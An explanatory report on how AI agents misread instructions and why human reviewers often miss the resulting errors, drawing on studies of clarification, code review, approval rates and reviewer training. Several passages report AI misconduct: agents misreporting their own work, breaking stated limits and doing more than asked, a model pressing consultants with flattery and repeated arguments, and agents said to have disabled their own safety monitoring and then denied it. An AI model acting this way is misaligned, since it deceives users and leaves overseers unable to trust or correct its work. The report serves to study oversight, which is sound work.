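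According to the guide, certain reply and routing actions in the ticketing system can automatically mark a ticket as resolved. The agent might have correctly understood that it should draft a reply, then used an action that also closed the ticket. The guide lists this kind of side effect under "unintended system interactions", separately from "misaligned task execution", in which a system pursues the wrong objective or automates steps that need human judgement.

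But the ticketing system doesn't fully explain why the closures began during the surge. If the agent had always used the same actions, it would probably have closed tickets before the surge too. It may have switched from saving drafts to using the reply function, perhaps because it treated clearing the backlog as part of its job. It would then have misread what the designers wanted, especially if they had never told it that its work ended with the draft.

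The action record could help decide between these explanations. If the agent issued a separate command to close each ticket, that would suggest it thought closing tickets was part of the task. If the record showed only replies or routing, followed by a status change made by the ticketing system, the closures would more likely be a side effect. An investigator would still need to know whether the agent had information about the automatic closure. If the tool's documentation described it, the agent could have foreseen the result.

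The guide's remedy works under either explanation. The department removes the agent's ability to send final replies or change a ticket's status, and the agent pauses automatically if it triggers a closure. The cause still matters to a reviewer, because someone who reads only the drafts could find them all accurate and well written and never learn that the tickets had closed.

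## How a misread instruction passes unnoticed

When one person misunderstands another, the mistake usually becomes clear within a few turns of conversation. The listener looks puzzled, asks a question or says something that doesn't fit, and the speaker explains. An agent can misread an instruction and finish the work without any such sign or correction.

### How people catch misunderstandings

People keep their common ground up to date as they talk, which Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding. In their account, a contribution to a conversation is complete only when the speaker has said something and the listener has given some evidence of having understood it. In a recorded conversation they discuss, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Both now have reason to believe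 that she understood the question.

People want positive evidence that they have been understood, not just an absence of complaints. Nods, "uh huh" and steady attention provide some, but a relevant reply is more useful because it shows how the listener took the words. In a joke that Clark and Brennan quote, Groucho Marx says he wants Chico to meet Mr Jones, and Chico asks where, which shows that he has mistaken an introduction for an appointment.

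How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what they are doing. They aim for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which is low for gossip and high for a telephone number. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation try to keep their combined effort low, so a speaker will often say something rough and let the listener help complete it. This works well when a manager is talking to a colleague who will ask, "Which customers do you mean?", but an agent given the same rough instruction may not ask.

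### What is missing with an agent

Colleagues manage to sort out misunderstandings by email, without tone of voice or facial expression, but an agent's replies can make a misunderstanding harder to notice. The agent may reply "I'll send the reminders now", which repeats the request without showing how the agent interpreted it. Its next message may be the finished work, dozens of actions later, and the user may have been doing something else in the meantime.

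Abbaschian sorts the causes of misunderstanding into eleven mechanisms. Eight of them, such as ambiguous phrasing or overestimating what the other person knows, mainly create a misunderstanding. Two mainly make an existing one worse. The last, repair failure, determines whether anyone notices the misunderstanding. It occurs when an exchange lacks the questions, confirmations or corrections that would expose the problem.

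Whether a misunderstanding exists is therefore a separate matter from whether anyone can detect it. Abbaschian writes the undetected case, in slightly simplified form, as

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ while q < γ

The first part repeats the previous section's definition of a misunderstanding, a difference in meaning large enough to matter. In the second part, q is the probability that such a misunderstanding exists, judged from what is visible in the exchange, and γ is the value of q at which someone would act on the suspicion. A large misreading may produce results odd enough to raise q quickly, but a small one with serious consequences can leave everything looking normal.

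People also do less to repair a conversation with a machine. Abbaschian cites a survey of twelve languages in which people began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, and an experiment in which they did so less often when they knew an artificial agent had produced the words they were hearing. Better writing by agents wouldn't solve this. An agent could misunderstand fewer requests and still leave users less able to notice the misunderstandings that remain. Abbaschian presents this as an implication of research on people, not as a finding about agents in use.

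### How often agents ask

The simplest fix is for the agent to ask a clarifying question before it starts work, but most agents seldom do. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated a computer for a range of simulated users, who left out requirements mainly when they wanted information. On those information-seeking tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of cases.

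Only 24% of the models' 609 questions concerned something the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. On tasks that called for an action, agents asked questions in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation, but in only 16% of cases where the user told them to act.

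*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested three research agents, which search for documents and write long answers. The researchers removed details such as the period, the place or the exact technical term from complete questions. They then sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user about the gap, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. The third response was the most common for all three agents.

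In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, where any guess is risky. Stating an assumption still gives a reviewer something to disagree with.

Developers can train agents to ask more clarifying questions. After the training described in *CLEAT* (2026), an agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test collection. For 84% of all the instructions, clear and vague, it correctly judged whether to ask. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that in software tasks, results often levelled off or got worse as agents asked more questions, while users had more to answer.

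Agents may also ask for the wrong kind of missing information. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if agents had received the information they requested. When goals were unclear, agents would have completed 15.4 percentage points more of the work, but the answers would have prevented few of the cases in which agents broke limits.

An agent can reasonably act without asking for clarification if the user will notice when the result needs correcting. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that weighs the benefit of a question against its drawbacks. In a version of the test where users could correct the result afterwards, asking often brought no benefit over acting first. A user who wanted a chart will notice if they receive a table, but other misreadings produce a result that looks just like the one the user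 wanted.

### From one reading to a finished job

Suppose a finance manager tells an agent to send reminders to customers with overdue invoices above $1,000. She means customers with at least one overdue invoice of that size, because the company doesn't chase smaller invoices by email. The agent applies the limit to each customer's total overdue balance, so a customer with four overdue invoices of $310 also gets a reminder.

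The request looks complete, so the agent doesn't ask what the limit applies to and the manager doesn't explain it. Abbaschian cites several studies of how people overestimate their own clarity. In one, people tapped out familiar tunes and greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognise them.

If a request doesn't make its meaning clear, an agent may rely on its model's training, which is a poor guide to one company's rules for chasing debts. When Wen and colleagues removed details from a question, the agents' searches used fewer words from the question and generally more words that appeared neither there nor in anything the agents had found. The researchers interpret this as the agents relying on what they had learned in training.

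Once the agent has settled on a reading, the later steps follow from it. It adds up each customer's overdue invoices, keeps the 212 customers who owe more than $1,000 and writes each of them an email listing the invoices and the total. Each step is correct given the one before, so nothing in the work prompts the agent to reconsider. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gives a similar example, though there the agent eventually realises, after spending 30 actions on a quarterly report, that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters.

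The agent may then test its work by confirming that every recipient owes more than $1,000, that the amounts match the ledger and that all 212 emails went out. These tests are sound, but they rely on the same reading of the instruction as the work did, so they can't show that the reading is wrong.

Wen and colleagues found that when a question lacked details, agents' answers met less of the original need, but the proportion of cited documents that supported the claims they were cited for didn't change significantly. A reviewer could therefore check every citation, find that each one supported its claim, and still have an answer to a different question.

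An agent may keep to its reading of an instruction even after the user gives a sign that it is wrong. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked for pagination, meaning separate pages that a visitor could move between. The agent instead made the page load more items as the visitor scrolled. When the developer asked how to get to the next page, the agent answered that pagination was already in place and no navigation was necessary.

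Finally, the agent reports, "I sent reminders to all 212 customers with overdue invoices above $1,000." This is true under the agent's reading of the instruction, unlike a claim to have run a test that it never ran. The agent also uses the manager's own phrase, which she reads with the meaning she intended, so the report seems to confirm that the agent did what she asked.

### What checking the emails can reveal

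Under the manager's reading, 175 customers should have received a reminder. The other 37 emails went to customers whose invoices were all $1,000 or less. If she opens a random sample of 10 emails, the chance that it includes at least one of the 37 is

1 − C(175, 10) / C(212, 10) ≈ 0.86

C(n, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 emails from n, so the fraction is the chance that all 10 come from the 175 she wanted.

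The 86% is only the chance that her sample includes an unwanted email. If she opens the one to the customer with four invoices of $310, she will see the right name, the right invoices and a correct total of $1,240, with every figure matching the ledger. To spot the mistake, she has to notice that although the total is above $1,000, no single invoice is. If she would notice this in one unwanted email out of three, her chance of discovering the problem from the sample falls to about 45%.

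Automation bias would make the reviewer even less likely to notice the problem, but she can miss it without that bias. Even if she carefully checks every email against the ledger, she can confirm only the amounts.

Now suppose the agent applies the limit correctly but reads "overdue" as more than 30 days late, perhaps because a report in the accounting software uses that cutoff. Of the 175 customers who should get a reminder, 64 are 30 days late or less and receive nothing. The 111 emails the agent sends all go to customers the manager wanted to remind.

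None of the 111 emails contains a mistake, so reading a sample, or even all of them, wouldn't help. At most she might notice that every invoice is more than 30 days late, which would seem odd only if she already knew that many customers had missed a more recent deadline. The evidence of the misreading is in the ledger, among the customers missing from the agent's work.

### What users notice

The largest study of such failures in real use comes from programming. Tang and colleagues collected 20,574 sessions between software developers and agents from 1,639 code repositories. Some developers had saved their chats in public repositories, and others had agreed to publish their logs.

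A language model read each session and listed the episodes in which the developer had corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed claims that the quoted conversation didn't support, which cut the list from 29,896 episodes to 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

The study covers two kinds of misalignment. Instruction misalignment means that the agent didn't do what the developer explicitly said. Intention misalignment means that it didn't work out what the developer meant beyond the literal words, which is closer to semantic misalignment. Tang and colleagues report their results by type of failure instead of by this distinction:

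| Type of failure | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a limit or rule the developer had stated | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes had more than one type of failure. Agents that misread an instruction often also did more than they were asked. In one episode, a developer who wanted only an explanation asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format. The developer then had to tell the agent that the whole presentation should be in landscape.

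In 44.10% of the misreadings, the developer's request left out something important. This figure is rough because causes were hard to judge from the logs. Two experts independently labelled the causes of 100 episodes and agreed on 65% of them.

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time or some trust in the agent. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. But these are mistakes that developers caught. The logs showed a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes. Of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49% and corrected itself in 2.99%. The harm therefore seems to have stayed small in large part because developers stepped in.

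Tang and colleagues counted a misreading only if the developer objected in the chat. Their study therefore misses any misreading that a developer fixed without comment or never noticed, a large gap that they acknowledge. Abbaschian describes the same bias across research on misunderstanding, where researchers usually learn of a misunderstanding only because somebody corrected it.

The discarded episodes suggest what could be missing. In about 2,700 of them, the language model that read the logs reported that the agent had misread the developer's intention, but there was no correction by the developer. Many of these reports were probably false alarms. Some could have been real misreadings that the developer accepted, but the logs don't show which.

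A lower rate of complaints is equally hard to interpret. Developers who used an agent in a code editor had 0.132 episodes per message, compared with 0.051 for those who used one on the command line, where people tend to hand over larger tasks. The command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes, or the developers may have seen less of what their agents did. The agents and tasks also differed between the two groups.

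### Failures that don't depend on a complaint

In a test with a known answer, researchers can tell that an agent has failed even if no user objects. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 170 failed runs, most of them from such tests, and gave one of nine labels to the first failure in each run from which the agent never recovered.

One label, "intent–plan misalignment", applies when an agent misinterprets the user's goal or limits and so makes the wrong plan. Judging by the published percentages, 13 of the 170 runs had this label: 6 of 39 in retail customer service, 4 of 44 in web and file tasks, 3 of 45 in a mixed collection and none of 42 in cloud-service troubleshooting. In another 21 runs, the agent couldn't finish because it lacked information, which a user would be more likely to notice.

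Some of the 13 runs may be planning mistakes rather than misreadings, because Barke and colleagues elsewhere describe the same category as forming the wrong plan from the correct intent. The figures also cover only failed runs, and the retail runs used GPT-4o, a much older model, so the figures don't show how often current agents misread requests.

The study shows how hard these failures are to diagnose. The annotators knew that every run had failed, but still spent an average of 20 to 24 minutes on each. An AI judge with only a checklist of definitions labeled the six retail runs in this category three times each, and chose the right label once in 18 attempts. When it also received a list of the specific rules each run had broken, it was right 11 times. The sample is tiny, but the results are consistent with what She and colleagues found when they gave models only definitions of misalignment.

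A reviewer in an office has a harder job than the annotators, because nobody has told her that the run failed.

### When one agent instructs another

A misreading can spread when one agent acts on another's output. Suppose the reminder agent, using the total balance, marks all 212 customers as "reminded" in the company's records. A week later, a second agent is told to stop credit for any customer who has been reminded and hasn't paid. It reads the records correctly and follows its instruction exactly, but some of the 37 customers who should never have received an email now can't place an order.

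The second agent does not know what the manager meant by "above $1,000". It has only a list of names, which does not show that the instruction could be read in more than one way. A reviewer will compare the second agent's work with the same list and find that they match.

Abbaschian imagines the same process with higher stakes. A head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more drastic reading. The ministry's assistant then treats the letter as an order and summarises it in confident wording, which the minister takes as a sign of urgency. Each step is an ordinary misunderstanding, but at no step would someone ask what the head of state meant.

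The first person to notice the misreading may be the customer with the four $310 invoices, who calls to ask why the company refused her order.

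## How staff review agents in practice

In most experiments on automation bias, people judge one recommendation at a time, such as a rating for a mammogram. A reviewer of an agent's work has to judge a long series of actions, most of which she didn't see.

Developers who use agents have more code to read, and they didn't write it themselves. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. Another spent a long time working out where to change something as small as a font size. Agents also work faster than developers can read, and asking for a correction doesn't save much time. Developers felt they had to reread everything after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

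Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that early errors in long plans compound over every later step. If an agent picks the wrong exchange rate in step 3 of 40, it can carry out the remaining 37 steps perfectly and still produce a wrong report. The reviewer, however, starts with the finished report and a summary written by the same system that chose the rate.

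### What 36 programmers missed

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) has the most detailed measurements of how people review an agent. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they had checked the system's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another became more careful only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Since people may not notice or remember their own lapses, the researchers then ran an experiment.

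Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python each used an agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a fault that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a hidden fault that the check missed. The code had to pass the check before participants could hand it over, but the researchers had told them that the check covered only basic functionality. Participants could reopen the written requirements at any time.

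Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

On most tasks, the reviewers did some of their own checks, but many of these could not have revealed the fault. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task wouldn't necessarily reveal this, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero but the code would return the full charge.

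Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without a targeted check. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where participants were checking but hadn't worked out what could be wrong. In five cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't realize what it meant.

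Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have been spent fixing the fault. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who counted clicks and keystrokes would therefore learn little about who was reviewing well.

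Programmers who knew Python better fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with a failed check, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done, but their confidence hardly changed.

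The 39% figure depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Office reviewers could do better on easier faults. But each participant had only one short function to read, and a third of the tasks contained a hidden fault. Someone reviewing a good agent's work has more to read and encounters errors less often, and people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

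### Shortcuts experienced developers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who used agents in their jobs, most of them every day, and describe four shortcuts the developers took when reviewing the agents' finished work.

Some developers judged the work by the plan. One read the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." This works only if the agent keeps to its plan, and agents often drop planned steps. Many developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that if people could guarantee the tests captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to read the code. The hidden faults in Dissanayake's experiment show that this is hard to guarantee.

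Developers also skimmed function names, the agent's explanations and its list of changes for anything odd. One compared the agent's stated reasoning with its changes and was satisfied when they matched. This check can reveal an agent that did something other than what it said, but not one that explained a mistaken approach and then followed it.

Finally, developers trusted agents more in areas they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias in this trust. Part of the problem is a lack of knowledge, because someone new to Go might have missed the same mistakes in a colleague's code. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, although both could have misread it in the same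 way.

The same person might use a shortcut on one job and not on another. A developer whose code had to fit into a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstration prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that the shortcuts are necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can follow, rather than laziness.

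That is a fair description of why people take shortcuts, but the interviews don't show which shortcuts are safe. The researchers didn't check the developers' work for errors, and most participants worked at one company. The participants were also experienced programmers who could have read the code, whereas an office worker reviewing a spreadsheet full of formulas may only be able to skim it.

### How often users approve

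Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. The gap between the two figures is more informative. Users usually see a plan while they are still thinking about the job, and it contains choices they can disagree with. A request to run a command interrupts them later, when they may be doing something else, and often gives them little to object to.

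To measure how well people review such requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

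Anthropic used these results to support replacing most approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, and employees might look harder at a command that could delete their own files. The decline over a session is uncertain too, because people who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests and may have been less careful from the start. But even at three times the testers' 13.6% catch rate, employees would still approve most dangerous commands.

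Many users don't see the requests at all. Anthropic reports that people start a quarter of their interactive sessions with permission checks turned off.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

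Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the difference, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but more than nine in ten turns still pass without an interruption.

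Part of the increase in interruptions could happen without any change in attention. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request. If she turns approvals off, she has to interrupt the agent instead, so the same objection counts as an interruption.

People also interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with errors. Anthropic's own model classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

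It is sensible to check an agent somewhat less if it has improved. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment gives little support to the idea that experience with agents by itself teaches people when to intervene. In that study, knowledge of Python was associated with catching faults.

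To tell automation bias from better-directed attention, a researcher would need to know whether users interrupted the agent when it was making a mistake, and how many mistakes they let through. A user who stops approving small edits one by one and watches closely when the agent is about to email customers has probably improved her reviewing, but one who turns approvals off and watches YouTube while the agent works, as one of Dissanayake's interviewees described doing, probably hasn't. Both would appear in Anthropic's figures as experienced users who approve automatically.

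Longer jobs give some reason for concern. Among agents built by its customers, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes less practical as a job gets longer, but an early mistake can also affect more of the later steps.

### Approval fatigue and oversight saturation

People who approve many requests may stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. The fall from 17% to 5% in the experiment with testers is consistent with this.

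Sometimes there are simply too many requests, however alert the reviewer is. Suppose several agents send her 120 requests a day, and each takes three minutes to check properly:

120 × 3 minutes = 360 minutes = 6 hours

If a reviewer has two hours a day for 120 requests, she can check 40 properly, at three minutes each, and approve the other 80 unread, or she can spend one minute on every request. If the company doubles the number of agents and the requests double too, checking them all properly would take 12 hours a day.

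In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can keep up with. The load grows with the number of agents. Reid and colleagues expect reviewers to trust outputs too much, approve by reflex and eventually disengage. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. The researchers base these predictions on older research and didn't measure the effects in people reviewing agents.

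They also warn that reviewers can be overloaded long before anything visibly goes wrong. If one request in 100 is wrong, the reviewer who leaves 80 unread each day approves about four wrong requests in a five-day week. Nearly everything she approves unread is fine, so she and her manager may conclude that two hours is enough for review.

Fatigue and saturation need different remedies. A break might restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it wouldn't give a saturated reviewer another four hours to review the work.

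But neither explains most of the misses in these studies. Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before 50 requests could have worn them down. Dissanayake's participants had no queue of requests and still left 61% of the hidden faults in place. Fewer requests would give reviewers time to check, but they would still have to look for the right thing.

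### Asking the agent to justify itself

A reviewer with doubts can ask the agent whether it is sure. Similarly, several of Dissanayake's participants asked the agent to check its own code or write tests for it. This can work if the reviewer understands what the tests cover. Another participant noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the program ignored capital letters, wrote a test for that and found the fault.

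Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which Steven Randazzo and colleagues recorded 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The consultants wrote 4,339 prompts, many of which asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions.

When a consultant questioned the recommendation, the model's replies repeated it and added statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and new assurances of effort, but reached the same conclusion. After further questions, they used a wider range of arguments. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". One reply contained an apology for the confusion, then a suggestion that the consultant hadn't provided any financial data.

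Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the study used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and that its business case may not have a correct answer. Newer models may concede more readily, and if the case has no correct answer, a model that keeps defending one brand isn't necessarily wrong. Walsh doesn't say how many consultants dropped a valid objection because of the model's replies, so the effect on their decisions is unclear.

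But a model that changed its answers more readily wouldn't solve the reviewer's problem, because she would still be judging its output by more output from the same system. If the model defends right and wrong answers equally well, she can't use a strong defence as evidence that an answer is right. Nor can she treat an apology and a changed answer as evidence of a mistake if the model produces them whenever she sounds doubtful.

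A reviewer can learn more by asking the agent for something she can check elsewhere. Asking "Are you sure about the total?" tends to bring more reassurance, but if she asks "Which invoices did you add up?", she can compare the list with the ledger and find out whether it is incomplete or wrong.

Reviewers also have reason to be cautious when they ask an agent what it did. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring and that one then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

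### How the two failures combine

The programmers in Dissanayake's experiment had an advantage over most office reviewers because they had written requirements for the code. Each hidden fault either broke one of those requirements or made the code fail in an unusual case. When an agent misreads a request, there may be no written requirement to check the work against.

Suppose an IT manager asks an agent to cancel unused software licences, meaning those nobody has used for a year. The agent uses a standard report that counts a licence as unused after 30 days, and it proposes to cancel 140. The manager checks ten of them, confirms that nobody has used them in the past 30 days, and approves the whole list. One of the 140 belongs to an accountant who needs the program only at the end of the financial year.

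The manager checked ten entries, and all of them were correct. But she judged them by a meaning of "unused" that she had taken from the agent's list. The correct entries probably made her more confident, much as passing tests reassured the programmers. To catch the mistake, she would have had to return to her request and work out what she had wanted before looking at the agent's list. If she had expected about 20 licences, 140 would have looked strange.

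Automation bias makes this kind of misreading more dangerous. A reviewer who suspects an output may reconstruct the request to see whether the agent understood it, but one who is inclined to accept the output sees no reason to, because the list looks complete and the meaning of "unused" seems settled. In the coding experiment, too, most failed reviews went wrong when participants decided what to check. Most of those who did check a risk specific to the task found the fault.

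Approving the cancellations one at a time doesn't solve this, because each one is correct if 30 days is the right limit. She is more likely to catch a wrong limit when she reviews the plan, since users seem more willing to object at that stage, but only if the plan states the 30 days.

An organisation that tests a reviewer only on visible mistakes can therefore overestimate how well she catches misreadings. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 jobs, 20 contain a wrong total and another 20 rest on a misread request. If the reviewer catches 70% of the wrong totals but only 20% of the misreadings, she misses 6 wrong totals and 16 misreadings. A manager who assumed she caught 70% of both would expect her to miss 12 errors, but she would miss 22. Even if she learned to catch every wrong total, she would still miss the 16 misreadings.

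## Whether training reduces automation bias

Organisations often respond to automation bias by training their staff, and IMDA tells them to in its framework. Researchers disagree about how much training can achieve. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But some experiments, both older and newer, have found that certain kinds of training reduce it.

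The case for training rests on five premises:

1. Reviewers can learn to recognise wrong outputs.
2. Instruction changes what they do, as well as what they know.
3. The change lasts.
4. It carries over to tasks and errors that the training didn't cover.
5. It makes reviewers better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, instead of just making them reject more of everything.

The last premise is easy to overlook, because an organisation that counts only the errors its staff catch can't tell whether the staff have become better at judging the work or just more suspicious of it.

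### Judgement and suspicion

Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. It treats how well a person can tell two kinds of thing apart as one quantity, and how readily she raises an alarm as another. For a reviewer, the first quantity is her sensitivity, d′:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A reviewer who rejects wrong and right outputs at the same rate has a d′ of 0, because her decisions don't distinguish between them.

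Suppose that before training a reviewer rejects 40% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. Her d′ is −0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.4. The table gives two possible results of a course, for a batch of 1,000 outputs of which 20 are wrong:

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | d′ | Errors caught, out of 20 | Good outputs rejected, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 8 | 49 |
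| After, if only more suspicious | 60% | 13% | 1.4 | 12 | 127 |
| After, if better at judging | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 12 | 49 |

Both courses would get the same score on a test containing only wrong outputs. But the reviewer who has only become more suspicious catches four more errors by sending back 78 more good outputs. If each good output takes ten minutes to recheck, the organisation spends 13 hours to catch four errors. That may be worthwhile for large payments but not for routine emails.

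Suspicion can also lead to better judgement. A reviewer who distrusts an invoice and opens the purchase order has more evidence, so her d′ should rise even if she has learned nothing about how agents fail. Her d′ stays the same if she rejects more invoices but examines only what she did before.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that tests of how people use AI at work must measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. Many trials of training report only whether people catch errors.

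### General lessons about AI

The simplest training is a lesson on how language models work and where they go wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a brief version in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned students in their last year of school to a control group or a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the recommendations were wrong.

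Students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text didn't significantly reduce this. Puppart and Aru also found that students who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations. If these students accepted just as many wrong recommendations and rejected more correct ones, their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, fell.

A longer course may help more, though the best-known trial can't show whether it does. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports the 2025 trial that Sánchez describes. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate outputs critically. Each physician then diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions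 from ChatGPT. About 70% of them did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the average loss there was about 28 points.

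The physicians in the trial still showed considerable automation bias after 20 hours of training, including some on critical evaluation. But all of them had taken the course, so the trial didn't test whether it helped. That would have required giving the same flawed suggestions to untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that added on-screen help. All 72 physicians had AI training, and three of the six suggestions again contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other kinds of language model. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

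This improvement came on top of training, which suggests that training had left room for it. The improvement may be larger than physicians would see in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models could probably spot a planted error in an otherwise good answer more easily than a mistake they would have made too.

The most encouraging result for general lessons comes from a French school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who hadn't attended solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

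Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, while the other pupils accepted 66.7%. When they accepted one, the workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their own final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3.

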